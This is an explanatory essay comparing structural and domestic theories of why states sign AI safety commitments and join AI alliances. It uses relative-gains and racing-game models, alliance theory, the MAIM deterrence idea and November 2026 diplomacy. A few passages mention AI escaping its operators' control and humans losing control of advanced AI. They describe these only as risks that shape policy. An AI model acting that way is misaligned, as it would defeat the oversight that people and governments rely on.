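# Structural and Domestic Explanations of States' AI Safety Commitments and AI Alliances

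## What are states' AI safety commitments and AI alliances, and what needs explaining?

Governments have been adopting common principles for artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2019, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich democracies, issued a set. Since 2023, much of what they sign has addressed dangers such as AI that could help someone make a weapon, break into a power grid or escape its operators' control. An AI safety commitment is a state's public promise to limit, test or report dangerous AI. Most are not legally binding. An AI alliance, or AI partnership, is a lasting arrangement in which states coordinate on the inputs to AI (chips, minerals, energy), access to the technology or its security. It need not include a defence treaty.

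States sign AI safety commitments and join AI alliances, but they also refuse them, drop them and come back to them. Scholars of international relations explain these choices in two broad ways. Structural explanations focus on a state's position among other states, above all its relative power, while domestic explanations focus on its leaders, parties, agencies, firms and voters.

The events of one week in November 2026 show why both AI safety commitments and AI alliances need explaining. On Sunday 15 November, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, a pact to protect AI supply chains. The text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints, names no adversary, but it warns of "hostile actors" and "non-market policies and practices", and American officials commonly use phrases like those about China. On Monday, the US Commerce Department tightened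 China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. On Thursday, President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, they agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

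Within five days, one government organised its partners to counter a rival's influence and struck a safety bargain with that rival. Bessent saw no tension between the two and said the bargain had "nothing to do with competition", but most theories of international politics give reason to doubt that.

### "Super intelligence" in American documents

Bessent called the technology "SI", short for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in letters, reports, websites and policy papers (printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). Statutes, old contracts and earlier regulations keep their wording.

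Researchers have long used the word more narrowly. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives the usual definition, a theoretical AI that surpasses human intellect in every domain. The order's third section instead defines SI as whatever federal law already counts as AI, roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set, including a bank's credit-scoring model. This definition may not last, since the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to propose a new one for Congress to enact.

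The change seems to have had domestic causes. Hindustan Times describes it as an attempt to soften public hostility to AI, and cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The term then spread abroad. The San Francisco Declaration uses "SI" throughout, with a footnote explaining that for some participants the term refers to artificial intelligence. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said after an earlier meeting in September that Trump and Xi had both agreed to the new term. Two months later Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, was still using "AI". An American promise about SI therefore concerns the same technology as a Chinese or British promise about AI.

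### Four kinds of commitment, by what they cost

States that sign these texts take on very different commitments, so grouping the texts together as "AI cooperation" hides most of what needs explaining.

Declarations are the least demanding commitments. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a statement that the most capable AI models could do serious, even catastrophic harm. The statement did not require them to change any laws or let inspectors into laboratories. Signing did make it harder for a government to deny the danger later, and exposed it to some embarrassment if it acted inconsistently with the statement. Lawyers call such texts soft law, in contrast to the hard law of treaties and statutes. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) note in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that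 soft law can still acquire considerable strength in practice, so a declaration may constrain governments more over time than it did when they signed it. But because signing demands so little, an insincere government can do it as easily as a sincere one, and a signature reveals little about a government's intentions. A refusal is better evidence, because it loses a government goodwill, and a government that won't sign such an undemanding text usually has a reason.

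In testing arrangements, government institutes share methods, staff, results or access to models in order to evaluate AI systems, as the British and American AI safety institutes agreed to do in April 2024. These arrangements require states to give up information. An institute that shows a partner how it got a model to produce dangerous instructions hands over a method that an attacker would want. A government that lets foreign testers examine an unreleased model also reveals how far its own firms have got. A partner without such firms has a different problem, because it comes to rely on access that the other side can cut off.

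Supply-chain partnerships limit a state's freedom to choose customers, suppliers and investors. The main example is Pax Silica, a US-led group that seven states founded in Washington in December 2025, according to Australia's official copy of the text, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). Members say they will cooperate in keeping sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". A country whose ports or telephone networks depend on Chinese money or equipment could suffer real losses and anger Beijing by doing so. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese newspaper, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). The State Department had said at the founding that the group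 was not meant to isolate any one country. Most of the effects on members are still to come. The San Francisco declaration mainly resolves to set up working groups, and until those groups act, it constrains its signatories little more than Bletchley did.

Rivals can easily announce an understanding, but keeping it can require a large sacrifice, because a state gives up a military or technical option with no assurance that the other side has done the same. If one side waits for human decisions and the other lets its machines act without them, the side that kept its word may lose the exchange. The Shenzhen understanding is an example, and outsiders could hardly tell whether anyone is keeping it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement after the talks included it. Xinhua's version, relayed by Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI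 In Military Situations* (2026), has Xi telling Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control", which is broader and vaguer than Bessent's rule for major military operations. The two governments have also discussed a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, which would oblige each to tell its chief rival about its own failures. Days before the summit, VOA, the American government's broadcaster, reported that the channel was not yet working.

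These differences matter for any test of the theories, because signing a commitment that imposes no burden provides almost no evidence about why states accept burdens.

### Where the causes might lie

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave international relations its standard way of sorting such explanations. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), he grouped explanations of war by whether they placed its causes in individuals (human nature or the temper and beliefs of leaders), in the internal make-up of states (their constitutions and economies), or in the international system, where no authority stands above states to enforce their promises or protect the weak. Scholars now call these the levels of analysis. Waltz thought then that the system made war possible, while individuals and states supplied the particular causes. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he built a theory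 on the system alone.

A structural explanation works at the level of the international system. It explains a state's behaviour by its position among other states, chiefly its relative power, and in its pure form does not depend on who governs. A domestic-level explanation covers both of Waltz's other levels, so it includes leaders and their perceptions as well as parties, agencies, firms, experts and voters.

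Each level of analysis gives a different explanation of the November week. At the level of the international system, the United States and China are the two leading AI powers and neither can rely on the other's promises, so Washington denies Beijing chips and gathers partners. They also agree on a limit because an accidental war would ruin both. This explanation does not mention Trump, which a structural theorist would count as a strength.

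Officials within the US government favor more than one policy. In his television interview, Treasury Secretary Bessent played down differences between his department and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. If the two departments want different policies, the outcome may depend on which has more influence with the president at the time.

The day after Shenzhen, Trump said he would forbid American companies to build data centres abroad and admitted that he had not yet discussed the idea with his advisers, according to *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24. Five days earlier, his government had signed the San Francisco Declaration with Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, two states that want such data centres on their soil. The distribution of power does not easily explain Trump's remark, but a structural theorist could fairly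 wait to see whether it becomes policy.

Explanations at different levels can all be partly true. The two camps disagree about whether the commitments would change if the government changed but the balance of power did not. Neoclassical realists try to combine the two views, arguing that international pressure sets the direction of policy, while perceptions and domestic institutions determine how a given state responds.

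### Power, interests and ideas

Tallberg and colleagues gave an early overview of the theories in 2023. They argued that research on the international governance of AI had been mostly descriptive and had explained little. They proposed borrowing three lines of explanation from the study of other international institutions.

Power-based explanations stress major states and the gaps in capability between them. States worry that a partner will gain more than they do, and this worry about relative gains can block a deal that would benefit both. Strong states also try to write rules that favour them. Interest-based explanations start from a shared problem. A country with lax rules may get ahead in military AI, and others then loosen their own rules to keep up, which leaves everyone less safe. A common minimum standard would benefit them all, and institutions help states reach it by supplying information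 and making promises easier to believe. Ideas-based explanations look at norms and the people who spread them. Tallberg and colleagues point to the similarity of ethical principles for AI across many countries, and to civil-society groups that pressed for fundamental rights in European Union policy.

Textbooks label these three realism, liberalism and constructivism. Tallberg and colleagues prefer to treat them as sources for narrower explanations, which is sensible, because the three do not correspond to Waltz's levels. Power operates mostly at the level of the system. Interests may come from the nature of the problem, which every government faces, or from a firm that lobbies one government. Fear of falling behind China is a fear about power, but the people who feel it are particular officials, who may be wrong about how close China is.

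Tallberg and colleagues also expected rivalry to be most zero-sum in military AI and to leave more room for mutual gain in civilian uses. The events of November 2026 fit this expectation poorly, since the rivals' reported bargain concerned military decisions, while the agreement that excluded China concerned commercial supply chains. The expectation may still be defensible, because avoiding an accidental war benefits both sides and advanced chips are hardly civilian goods. Tallberg and colleagues themselves mention the arms-control talks of the Cold War, in which enemies limited their weapons.

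The scheme aims to explain why international rules take the shape they do. A larger gap is that it does much less to explain why one government signs and its successor withdraws. It includes firms and campaigners but does not treat elections as a separate factor.

### Why the answer matters

If structural factors determine states' commitments, a new government changes little. People who want binding safety agreements should then work on making them acceptable to rivals, for example by developing ways to check compliance, rather than count on a friendlier president. If domestic politics determines commitments, they can be won or lost at an election. A country that signs an agreement with Washington in 2026 then has to consider what the next president might do after taking office in January 2029. US policy could change a lot. Trump has promised to resist "any form of globalist regulation" of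 AI, while Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November 2026 for a pause in advanced AI development.

The American record seems to support domestic explanations only in part. After returning to office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's main order on AI, published as the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Within days he issued a replacement, the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House says he "eliminated" his predecessor's AI policies at once. An administration has reason to exaggerate such a break, and chip controls show more continuity. Biden's government imposed sweeping limits on sales to China in 2022, and Trump's was tightening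 limits in November 2026, though it also licensed some sales.

Official reasons also do not settle what explains a policy. Another Trump order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), justifies a domestic policy by America's "dominance across many domains". This is the language of structural theory, but it may either describe the real cause or be meant to please the government's supporters at home.

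### Timeline, 2023 to November 2026

- **February 2023:** The Netherlands hosts the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).
- **30 October 2023:** Biden signs his executive order on AI.
- **1–2 November 2023:** Britain hosts the Bletchley summit.
- **May 2024:** South Korea and Britain hold the follow-up summit in Seoul.
- **November 2024:** Government AI safety institutes hold the first meeting of their international network, in San Francisco.
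- **23 January 2025:** Trump signs his replacement for Biden's order.
- **February 2025:** The United States and Britain refuse to sign the declaration of the Paris summit. Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- **June 2025:** The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- **12 December 2025:** Seven states sign the Pax Silica Declaration.
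- **September 2026:** Trump and Xi agree to set up an AI safety channel. Trump orders federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence".
- **15 November 2026:** Ten states sign the San Francisco Declaration.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.

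## What would competition for relative position lead states to do?

Structural theorists use "anarchy" to mean the lack of any authority above states. Long periods of calm are possible under anarchy, but a government has no court backed by police to turn to if a partner breaks a treaty, and it cannot count on help if it is attacked.

Governments also cannot be sure what other governments intend, and those intentions may change after a coup or an election. They therefore watch what others could do as well as what they say. Their safety depends on relative power, since an army strong enough to hold off a weak neighbour may not hold off a strong one. A government will therefore be reluctant to accept limits on anything that adds to its power, because it can't be certain that its rivals will observe the same limits.

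Waltz gave this argument its standard form in *Theory of International Politics*. He assumed that states want at least to survive, and that they face the same tasks and differ mainly in their capabilities. Earlier realists such as Hans Morgenthau had traced the struggle for power to human nature, and Morgenthau called this desire for power the *animus dominandi*. Waltz's 1988 article *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* contrasts his theory with that view. In his account, governments that only want to be left alone can still end up arming against one another.

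In what political scientists call the security dilemma, one state arms to feel safer, its neighbours feel less safe and arm in turn, and the first state may finish no better off. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and outsiders can't tell which of the two a state is preparing for. The second condition applies to AI. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the defender who patches them and the attacker who exploits them, and a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show which use its owner intends.

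A theory built to explain military competition may not fit AI. Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), accepted that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumed have changed. But he counted new weapons, even nuclear ones, as changes within the system that left states as dependent on their own efforts as before. AI firms are harder to fit into his theory than new weapons are. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, puts American private investment in AI above $109 billion in 2024, compared with roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Counting those firms' chips as part of America's national power assumes that Washington can direct how the firms use them.

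### Defensive and offensive realism

Realists disagree about how much power a state should want. Waltz thought that states seek enough to be secure, and that a state which seeks more usually provokes others to combine against it. Scholars now call this defensive realism. John Mearsheimer, in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), argued that no government can know how much is enough, so the safest course is to be far stronger than everyone else. In his version, offensive realism, great powers try to dominate their own region and look for chances to gain on their rivals whenever the likely losses are acceptable.

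The two versions of realism differ most over what a state with a safe lead in AI would do. A defensive realist would expect it to consider limits that also bind its rivals, because it has little to gain from frightening them. An offensive realist would expect it to keep trying to extend its lead, and to sign only agreements that slow others down or require what it already planned to do. Much actual behaviour fits both predictions. Controls on chip exports, for example, could protect a lead or widen it, and the officials who write them may not have decided which they intend.

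### Relative gains: a worked example

In the 1980s, scholars such as Robert Keohane and Robert Axelrod argued that states could cooperate a good deal even under anarchy. They saw cheating as the main obstacle and argued that international institutions could reduce it by monitoring behaviour and making the same states deal with each other repeatedly. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, replied that they had misunderstood the effects of anarchy. A state may turn down an agreement even if nobody would break it, because its partner would gain more and might use that advantage against it later.

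Grieco put the point in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

In Grieco's model, a state values an agreement according to its own gain and the gap between that gain and its partner's. The coefficient k measures how sensitive the state is to the gap, so a state with a k of zero considers only its own gain. Grieco expected k to be higher between old adversaries than between allies, higher in security than in trade, and higher when the state is in decline or its partner can easily turn gains into power. Dealings between the United States and China over advanced AI meet most of these conditions.

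Suppose an AI agreement would bring one state a gain of 4 and its partner a gain of 6, and that refusing leaves both at zero. If k is the weight the first state gives to the gap between their gains, the agreement is worth 4 − 2k to that state. The state signs if k is 1, because the agreement is worth 2, but refuses if k is above 2. If k is 3, for example, the agreement is worth −2, so the state gives up a gain of 4 to prevent its rival from gaining 6.

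Now suppose the agreement also spares each side a loss of 6, such as from an accident that would damage both countries equally. The gains rise to 10 and 12, while the gap stays at 2. The agreement is now worth 10 − 2k to the state, which refuses only if k exceeds 5. The state with a k of 3, which turned down the first agreement, accepts this one.

Under structural theory, rivals can therefore cooperate when the danger they share is large compared with the advantage one of them would gain. The theory's critics disagree with this less than the debate suggests. In their 1995 reply to Mearsheimer, Keohane and Martin agreed that institutionalists expect cooperation only where states have significant common interests.

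But governments have to estimate the shared danger. In the example, a state with a k of 3 signs only if it puts the shared loss above 2. Two governments facing the same partner, text and balance of power will therefore decide differently if one puts the loss at 1 and the other at 3. Leaders choose among estimates from scientists, intelligence agencies and firms. A structural theorist can answer that governments facing a common danger eventually learn its size, as they did with nuclear weapons, but they are still arguing about the size of the danger from AI.

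The formula has two other weaknesses. First, nobody can observe k directly, so its value has to come from something known beforehand, such as how hostile the partners are. An analyst who infers a high k from a state's refusal to cooperate can't then use it to explain that refusal. Second, Grieco thought that states mainly fear falling behind, but his formula gives pulling ahead the same weight as falling behind. Taken literally, it implies that a state with a k above 0.5 would accept a loss of 1 to inflict a loss of 3 on a rival. This describes export controls rather well, but it is an odd description of the cautious states Grieco had in mind.

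His distinction between cheating and unequal gains matters for AI because most technical proposals address cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie 2025) proposes building a small security processor into AI chips to show whether their owners are keeping to agreed rules. Two hostile blocs could each supply one such processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed, so neither bloc would have to trust the other's work. This could make promises about AI much easier to believe. But a state would still refuse an agreement that it expected to leave it further behind even if everyone complied, unless the terms also dealt with the gap. Aarne and Petrie do consider guarantees about the balance of power itself.

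### Two games about racing

Two recent game theory papers reach opposite conclusions about whether states would race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at all kinds of mental work. The conclusions differ because of one assumption.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. In a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each state does best by holding back if its rival holds back and racing if its rival races. Two states in a trust dilemma can therefore keep an agreement as long as each expects the other to keep it.

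Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the contest between nations as a prisoner's dilemma. They define a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a rivalry coefficient, ψ. They also assume that safety work slows capability growth, so a country that pauses alone loses ground. They conclude that rivals will cut safety to the lowest level they can survive with.

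Suppose racing brings a capability of 2, pausing brings a capability of 1, and ψ is 1.5. A country that races alone then scores 0.5, and one that pauses alone scores −2. If both pause, each scores −0.5, and if both race, each scores −1. Each country scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does, but both would still prefer a joint pause to a joint race.

The result depends on the formula having no term for the harm that an uncontrolled AI would do. Catalini and colleagues justify the omission by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while loss of control lies in the future. Without such a term, a state does better by racing at any value of ψ. If ψ is below 1, a joint race even scores better than a joint pause, so the formula produces a dilemma only when rivalry is intense. When rivalry is weaker, the case for restraint has to rest on the omitted harm.

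In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also start from a prisoner's dilemma, then change three of its payoffs. The figures are one state's payoffs in each situation.

| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | It races alone | Both race | It holds back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Racing is more dangerous than its advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
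| A lead may not bring domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They lower the value of a joint race because haste leaves less time for safety research, raises the chance that humans lose control, and may tempt a losing state to start a preventive war. They lower the value of racing alone because they doubt that a lead would give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everyone else, since a rival slightly behind could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. They raise the value of joint restraint, arguing that rivals could share safety research and might become less likely to fight.

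Only the last change, which raises the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5, gives a state a positive reason to match a rival's restraint. After the first two changes, racing still ties with holding back if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and does better if the rival races (1 against 0). After the last change, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above one in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to trust only the order of the payoffs, so the exact threshold means little. They give plausible reasons for raising the payoff for joint restraint, but they don't assess how likely states are to achieve cooperation on the scale required.

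The papers disagree about whether a state gains more by racing while its rival holds back than by holding back too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say it does not. Under Catalini and colleagues' formula it always does, because the formula counts a lead but not the danger.

If the states in the bottom row also care about gaps in payoffs, Grieco's formula makes racing alone worth 3 + 3k, since the racer finishes 3 ahead, while joint restraint stays at 5. Once k exceeds two-thirds, racing alone becomes the better choice and the trust dilemma turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Two governments could therefore agree entirely about the dangers of AI and still race if they were hostile enough to push k above that threshold.

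Both papers recommend changing the payoffs. Catalini and colleagues want democracies to make access to their markets conditional on safety standards that outsiders can check. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour agreements with monitoring and penalties. They also warn that a government that races may cause the race it feared by convincing its rival that restraint is hopeless.

### When relative gains matter less

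Robert Powell, in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), questioned whether states have a fixed dislike of gaps in gains. He modelled states that cared only about their own welfare but could go to war. They rejected unequal deals when the likely losses from fighting were low enough to make war tempting, because a partner could use its larger gain to conquer them. When the likely losses were high, they accepted such deals. In Grieco's terms, k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, depends on how usable force is. Nuclear weapons should lower k between great powers, and an AI system that could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces would raise it.

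Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but much less when there are more competitors. Among many states, one that refuses every unequal deal falls behind all those that keep making deals. If Britain and Japan share methods for testing AI and Japan benefits more, Britain still gains on every state outside the arrangement. Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less when the underlying situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs in the table follow the same pattern, since any k above zero produces a prisoner's dilemma in the third row, but k must exceed two-thirds to produce one in the fourth.

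A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, disputes Snidal's conclusions for public goods among many states. Safer AI is partly a public good, because states that sign no agreement also benefit when others avoid an accident, so the objection deserves attention. However, it rests on the project applicant's own master's dissertation.

Snidal's argument is least reassuring for the states where AI is most advanced. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in AI chip clusters in May 2025 and China had 15%. Concern about relative gains should obstruct cooperation between those two about as much as Grieco expected, and should obstruct it less among other states.

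### Why states form AI alliances

Waltz held that states balance against power by building up their own strength or by allying with others. If we apply this simply to AI, we would expect most countries to align against the United States, but many rich ones have aligned with it.

Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, and that a threat depends on a state's total power, proximity, offensive capability and apparent aggressiveness. Japan may therefore reasonably worry more about China than about the United States, which is stronger but farther away. Walt's theory fits the facts better than Waltz's, but it is less purely structural. Power and distance are features of the international system, whereas perceptions of aggressiveness depend partly on the observer and may change when a new government takes office.

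Alliances create new risks for a state, including two that Glenn Snyder named in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). Abandonment is the risk that an ally will not help when needed, and entrapment is the risk that an ally will drag the state into a dispute it doesn't share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. For example, a country that depends on American chips can show its loyalty by barring Chinese suppliers, which makes the United States less likely to abandon it but China more likely to punish it. If the country keeps its distance from the United States, it avoids that dispute but may receive chips only after other countries do.

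This kind of dependence gives power to whoever controls the bottleneck. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman observed that economic networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a government with authority over a hub can use it to gather information or to shut others out. They called the second use the chokepoint effect. AI has several such hubs. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest features.

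Chokepoints complicate the usual ranking of states by size. Waltz expected each superpower in a two-power world to rely mainly on its own resources and so pay little attention to its allies. The United States cannot rely on itself so easily while it needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Using a chokepoint also weakens it, because the targets start building replacements and other customers see that they could be cut off too. Farrell and Newman added that a government can use a chokepoint only if it has domestic laws and agencies capable of controlling the firms at the hub.

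Some states hedge, keeping ties with rival powers so as not to depend wholly on either. A hedging state might rent American computing power, run Chinese models and join discussions organised by both countries. This becomes harder to sustain if either power insists on exclusive loyalty. According to Segal, middle powers such as India, the Gulf states and the European Union hope to need Washington and Beijing less by becoming strong in some part of the AI supply chain. He doubts that many can. If AI starts to speed up its own development, the United States and China may get too far ahead for others to catch up.

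### Structural reasoning in *Superintelligence Strategy*

The best-known application of these ideas to AI comes from outside academic international relations. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running Scale AI, a data company. They begin much as Waltz did, arguing that without a central authority, states must rely on their own strength and try to preserve their relative power. They use "superintelligence" in the researchers' sense, not the American government's.

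On their account, AI raises the stakes in two ways. If software can do the work of skilled employees, a country's economic power will depend on how many advanced chips it has as well as on its people. AI might also produce weapons that overturn the military balance, for instance by locating a rival's hidden nuclear submarines. A country that tried to build superintelligence would threaten the others whether it succeeded or lost control of the result.

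Hendrycks and colleagues derive from this a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival making a bid for dominance would sabotage the project, first covertly, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by striking data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the bid. They claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and suggest ways to keep it stable, such as telling rivals in advance how a confrontation would escalate and building data centres far from cities.

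The paper's scheme leaves room for both cooperation and rivalry. States have a common interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, so they can track chips much as they track uranium, while each builds its own chip factories and adopts AI in its armed forces. An agreement between adversaries who are also competing over supply chains would be consistent with this scheme.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that MAIM assumes something like defensive realism, with survival as each state's first concern. They doubt that MAIM would last, because better algorithms and more efficient chips would eventually let states do without the huge data centres that make good targets. The threat of sabotage also works only if governments already take superintelligence seriously. A leader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will see no reason to stop, and may take a rival's sabotage for an ordinary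 act of war. MAIM thus depends on what leaders believe, which the distribution of power alone does not determine.

Structural theory is also awkward as advice, because states would have little need for a paper recommending this strategy if the international system already pushed them towards it.

### Five structural predictions

If relative position drives what states do about AI, their behaviour should follow a pattern that survives changes of government.

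1. A leading state will refuse limits on its own most advanced systems, deny rivals the inputs they lack, and support rules that others would find harder to meet. It will become more willing to accept limits as a rival catches up, because an equal limit then costs both sides about the same.

2. A challenger will oppose controls that preserve the leader's advantage. It will ask for open access to technology, prefer international bodies in which every state has a vote, and build substitutes at home. It won't agree to a freeze while it is behind, but it will sign texts that leave it free to catch up.

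3. Allies will restrict their dealings with the leader's rival in return for access and protection, and they will do so more readily the closer they are to that rival and the fewer other suppliers they have. Fear of abandonment should lead them to keep some AI capacity of their own. Fear of entrapment should lead them to avoid naming the rival in what they sign.

4. Unaligned states will join both sides' groupings for as long as membership is cheap and not exclusive. If they have to choose, they will lean towards the power that controls what they can't replace, unless that power is also the one they fear.

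5. Pledges of low military value will attract many signatures, including those of rivals. Pledges that would rule out a useful weapon will attract few of the states able to build it, or will contain enough exceptions to be harmless. Rivals will accept a strict military limit only when both think the shared danger is large and each can check on the other, or when the pledge forbids something neither intended to do.

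## How could domestic politics and leaders' perceptions change what states do?

Structural theories assume that every state wants security and focus on how states pursue it. Domestic theories try to explain where a government's aims come from and why governments under similar pressure make different choices. Moravcsik's *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997) gave a systematic version of the domestic explanation.

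Moravcsik begins with individuals and private groups, who want different things and organise to get them. The state is an institution that coalitions of these groups capture and recapture. It always represents some people better than others, and in an extreme case it might represent a single tyrant. The people it represents determine its preferences, meaning how it ranks possible outcomes before it considers what other states are doing. Moravcsik separates these preferences from strategies, which are the means a government chooses after considering its rivals.

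A government that spends more on weapons because its adversary is arming has changed only its strategy, and a realist can explain that. If it spends more because a new ruling elite wants more territory, its preferences have changed, and the explanation is domestic. The same distinction applies to AI safety pledges. A government may drop a pledge after a rival releases a better model and still have its old aims. But if it drops the pledge because its new ministers think the danger is imaginary, it probably isn't reacting to the rival at all.

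Moravcsik traces states' preferences to three sources: people's ideas about what their state is for, their gains and losses from business across borders, and the rules that give some groups more say than others. He calls this liberal theory. In a later primer, *Liberal Theories of International Relations*, Moravcsik (2022) explains that "liberal" here does not refer to left-wing parties, faith in international institutions or a prediction that states will cooperate. Two governments can each represent their supporters faithfully and still clash because their supporters want incompatible things. How much a state cares about a dispute also affects who wins. Moravcsik cites Vietnam and Chechnya, where the weaker side made up for its lack of power with stronger resolve.

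Rose (1998) pointed out in *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* that the main difficulty for purely domestic theories is that states with similar domestic systems often behave differently abroad, while dissimilar states in similar situations often behave alike. Purely structural theories have the opposite difficulty, because states in similar positions don't always act alike.

### Who changes policy, and how

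A leader who misjudges a rival can change policy even if the rival has done nothing new. Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), argued that decision-makers tend to fit new information to what they already believe and to see other governments as more unified and calculating than they are. Chinese officials could therefore take the supply-chain pact, the new chip rules and the Shenzhen bargain of November 2026 for parts of one American plan, even if different departments had pushed for each. Leaders can also misjudge how dangerous AI is. To detect misperception, we would look for officials who drew different conclusions from the same intelligence, and for a policy that changed when one of them replaced another. Minutes and memoirs are better evidence than speeches, because leaders sometimes exaggerate a danger on purpose. Few minutes or memoirs have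 had time to appear since 2023.

Political parties come to office with settled views about regulation, allies and international bodies, and they act on them through appointments and executive orders. If party ideology drives AI policy, commitments should change within months of a change of government, even if foreign rivals' behavior has barely changed. Parties with similar outlooks should also take similar positions in different countries. But AI develops so fast that a rival's capabilities can change during an election campaign, so it helps to check whether the outgoing government was already rethinking its policy.

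Agencies defend their budgets, staff and authority. Graham Allison, in *Essence of Decision* (1971), described foreign policy as partly the outcome of bargaining among officials whose views depend on the posts they hold. A testing institute will tend to favour commitments that require testing, and a defence ministry will tend to oppose limits on weapons it plans to buy. Agencies draft the options that ministers choose from, and they can carry out a decision quickly or slowly. Their influence should appear in positions that survive a change of government, and may also appear in what a country demands abroad. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, recalled that in the talks on the law of the sea, the US Defense Department cared most about sea lanes and the Interior Department about mining the seabed. He warned that if each department sets the position on its own subject, other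 countries are almost sure to reject the package.

Firms lobby governments in every industry, but developers of advanced AI also control access to unreleased models, which governments need for testing. A testing institute can't examine such a model unless the developer provides it voluntarily or is legally required to. Firms can also threaten to move their assets abroad. Moravcsik treats this kind of exit as a substitute for formal representation because it constrains what a government can do. If firms' interests explain a commitment, its terms should resemble what the leading firms already do. For example, a rule that developers must test models before release costs little to a company that already does so and may burden a smaller competitor.

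Experts have most influence when a problem is new and politicians are unsure what to think about it. In a 1992 article, Peter Haas described "epistemic communities", networks of specialists who share beliefs about how something works, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. Emanuel Adler argued in the same year that American specialists had developed the idea of nuclear arms control and helped spread it to the Soviet Union, which made the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences easier to reach. If AI safety researchers have a similar influence, governments in very different strategic positions should adopt the same terms and tests after contact with the same researchers. Because many of these researchers work for AI developers, their influence may be hard to separate from that of the firms.

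Voters seldom choose a government for its AI diplomacy, but they influence that diplomacy when politicians expect to be punished for a decision. Punishment is more likely over a visible local problem, such as a data centre that raises electricity bills, than over an accident that may never happen. Putnam noted that public controversy often draws in groups that would lose little if talks failed, which leaves negotiators less room to compromise. Public fear of AI could therefore lead to stricter rules at home without making international agreements easier. If voters influence AI policy, it should shift as elections approach and differ between democracies where the public is worried and those where it is not.

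### Bargaining at home and abroad

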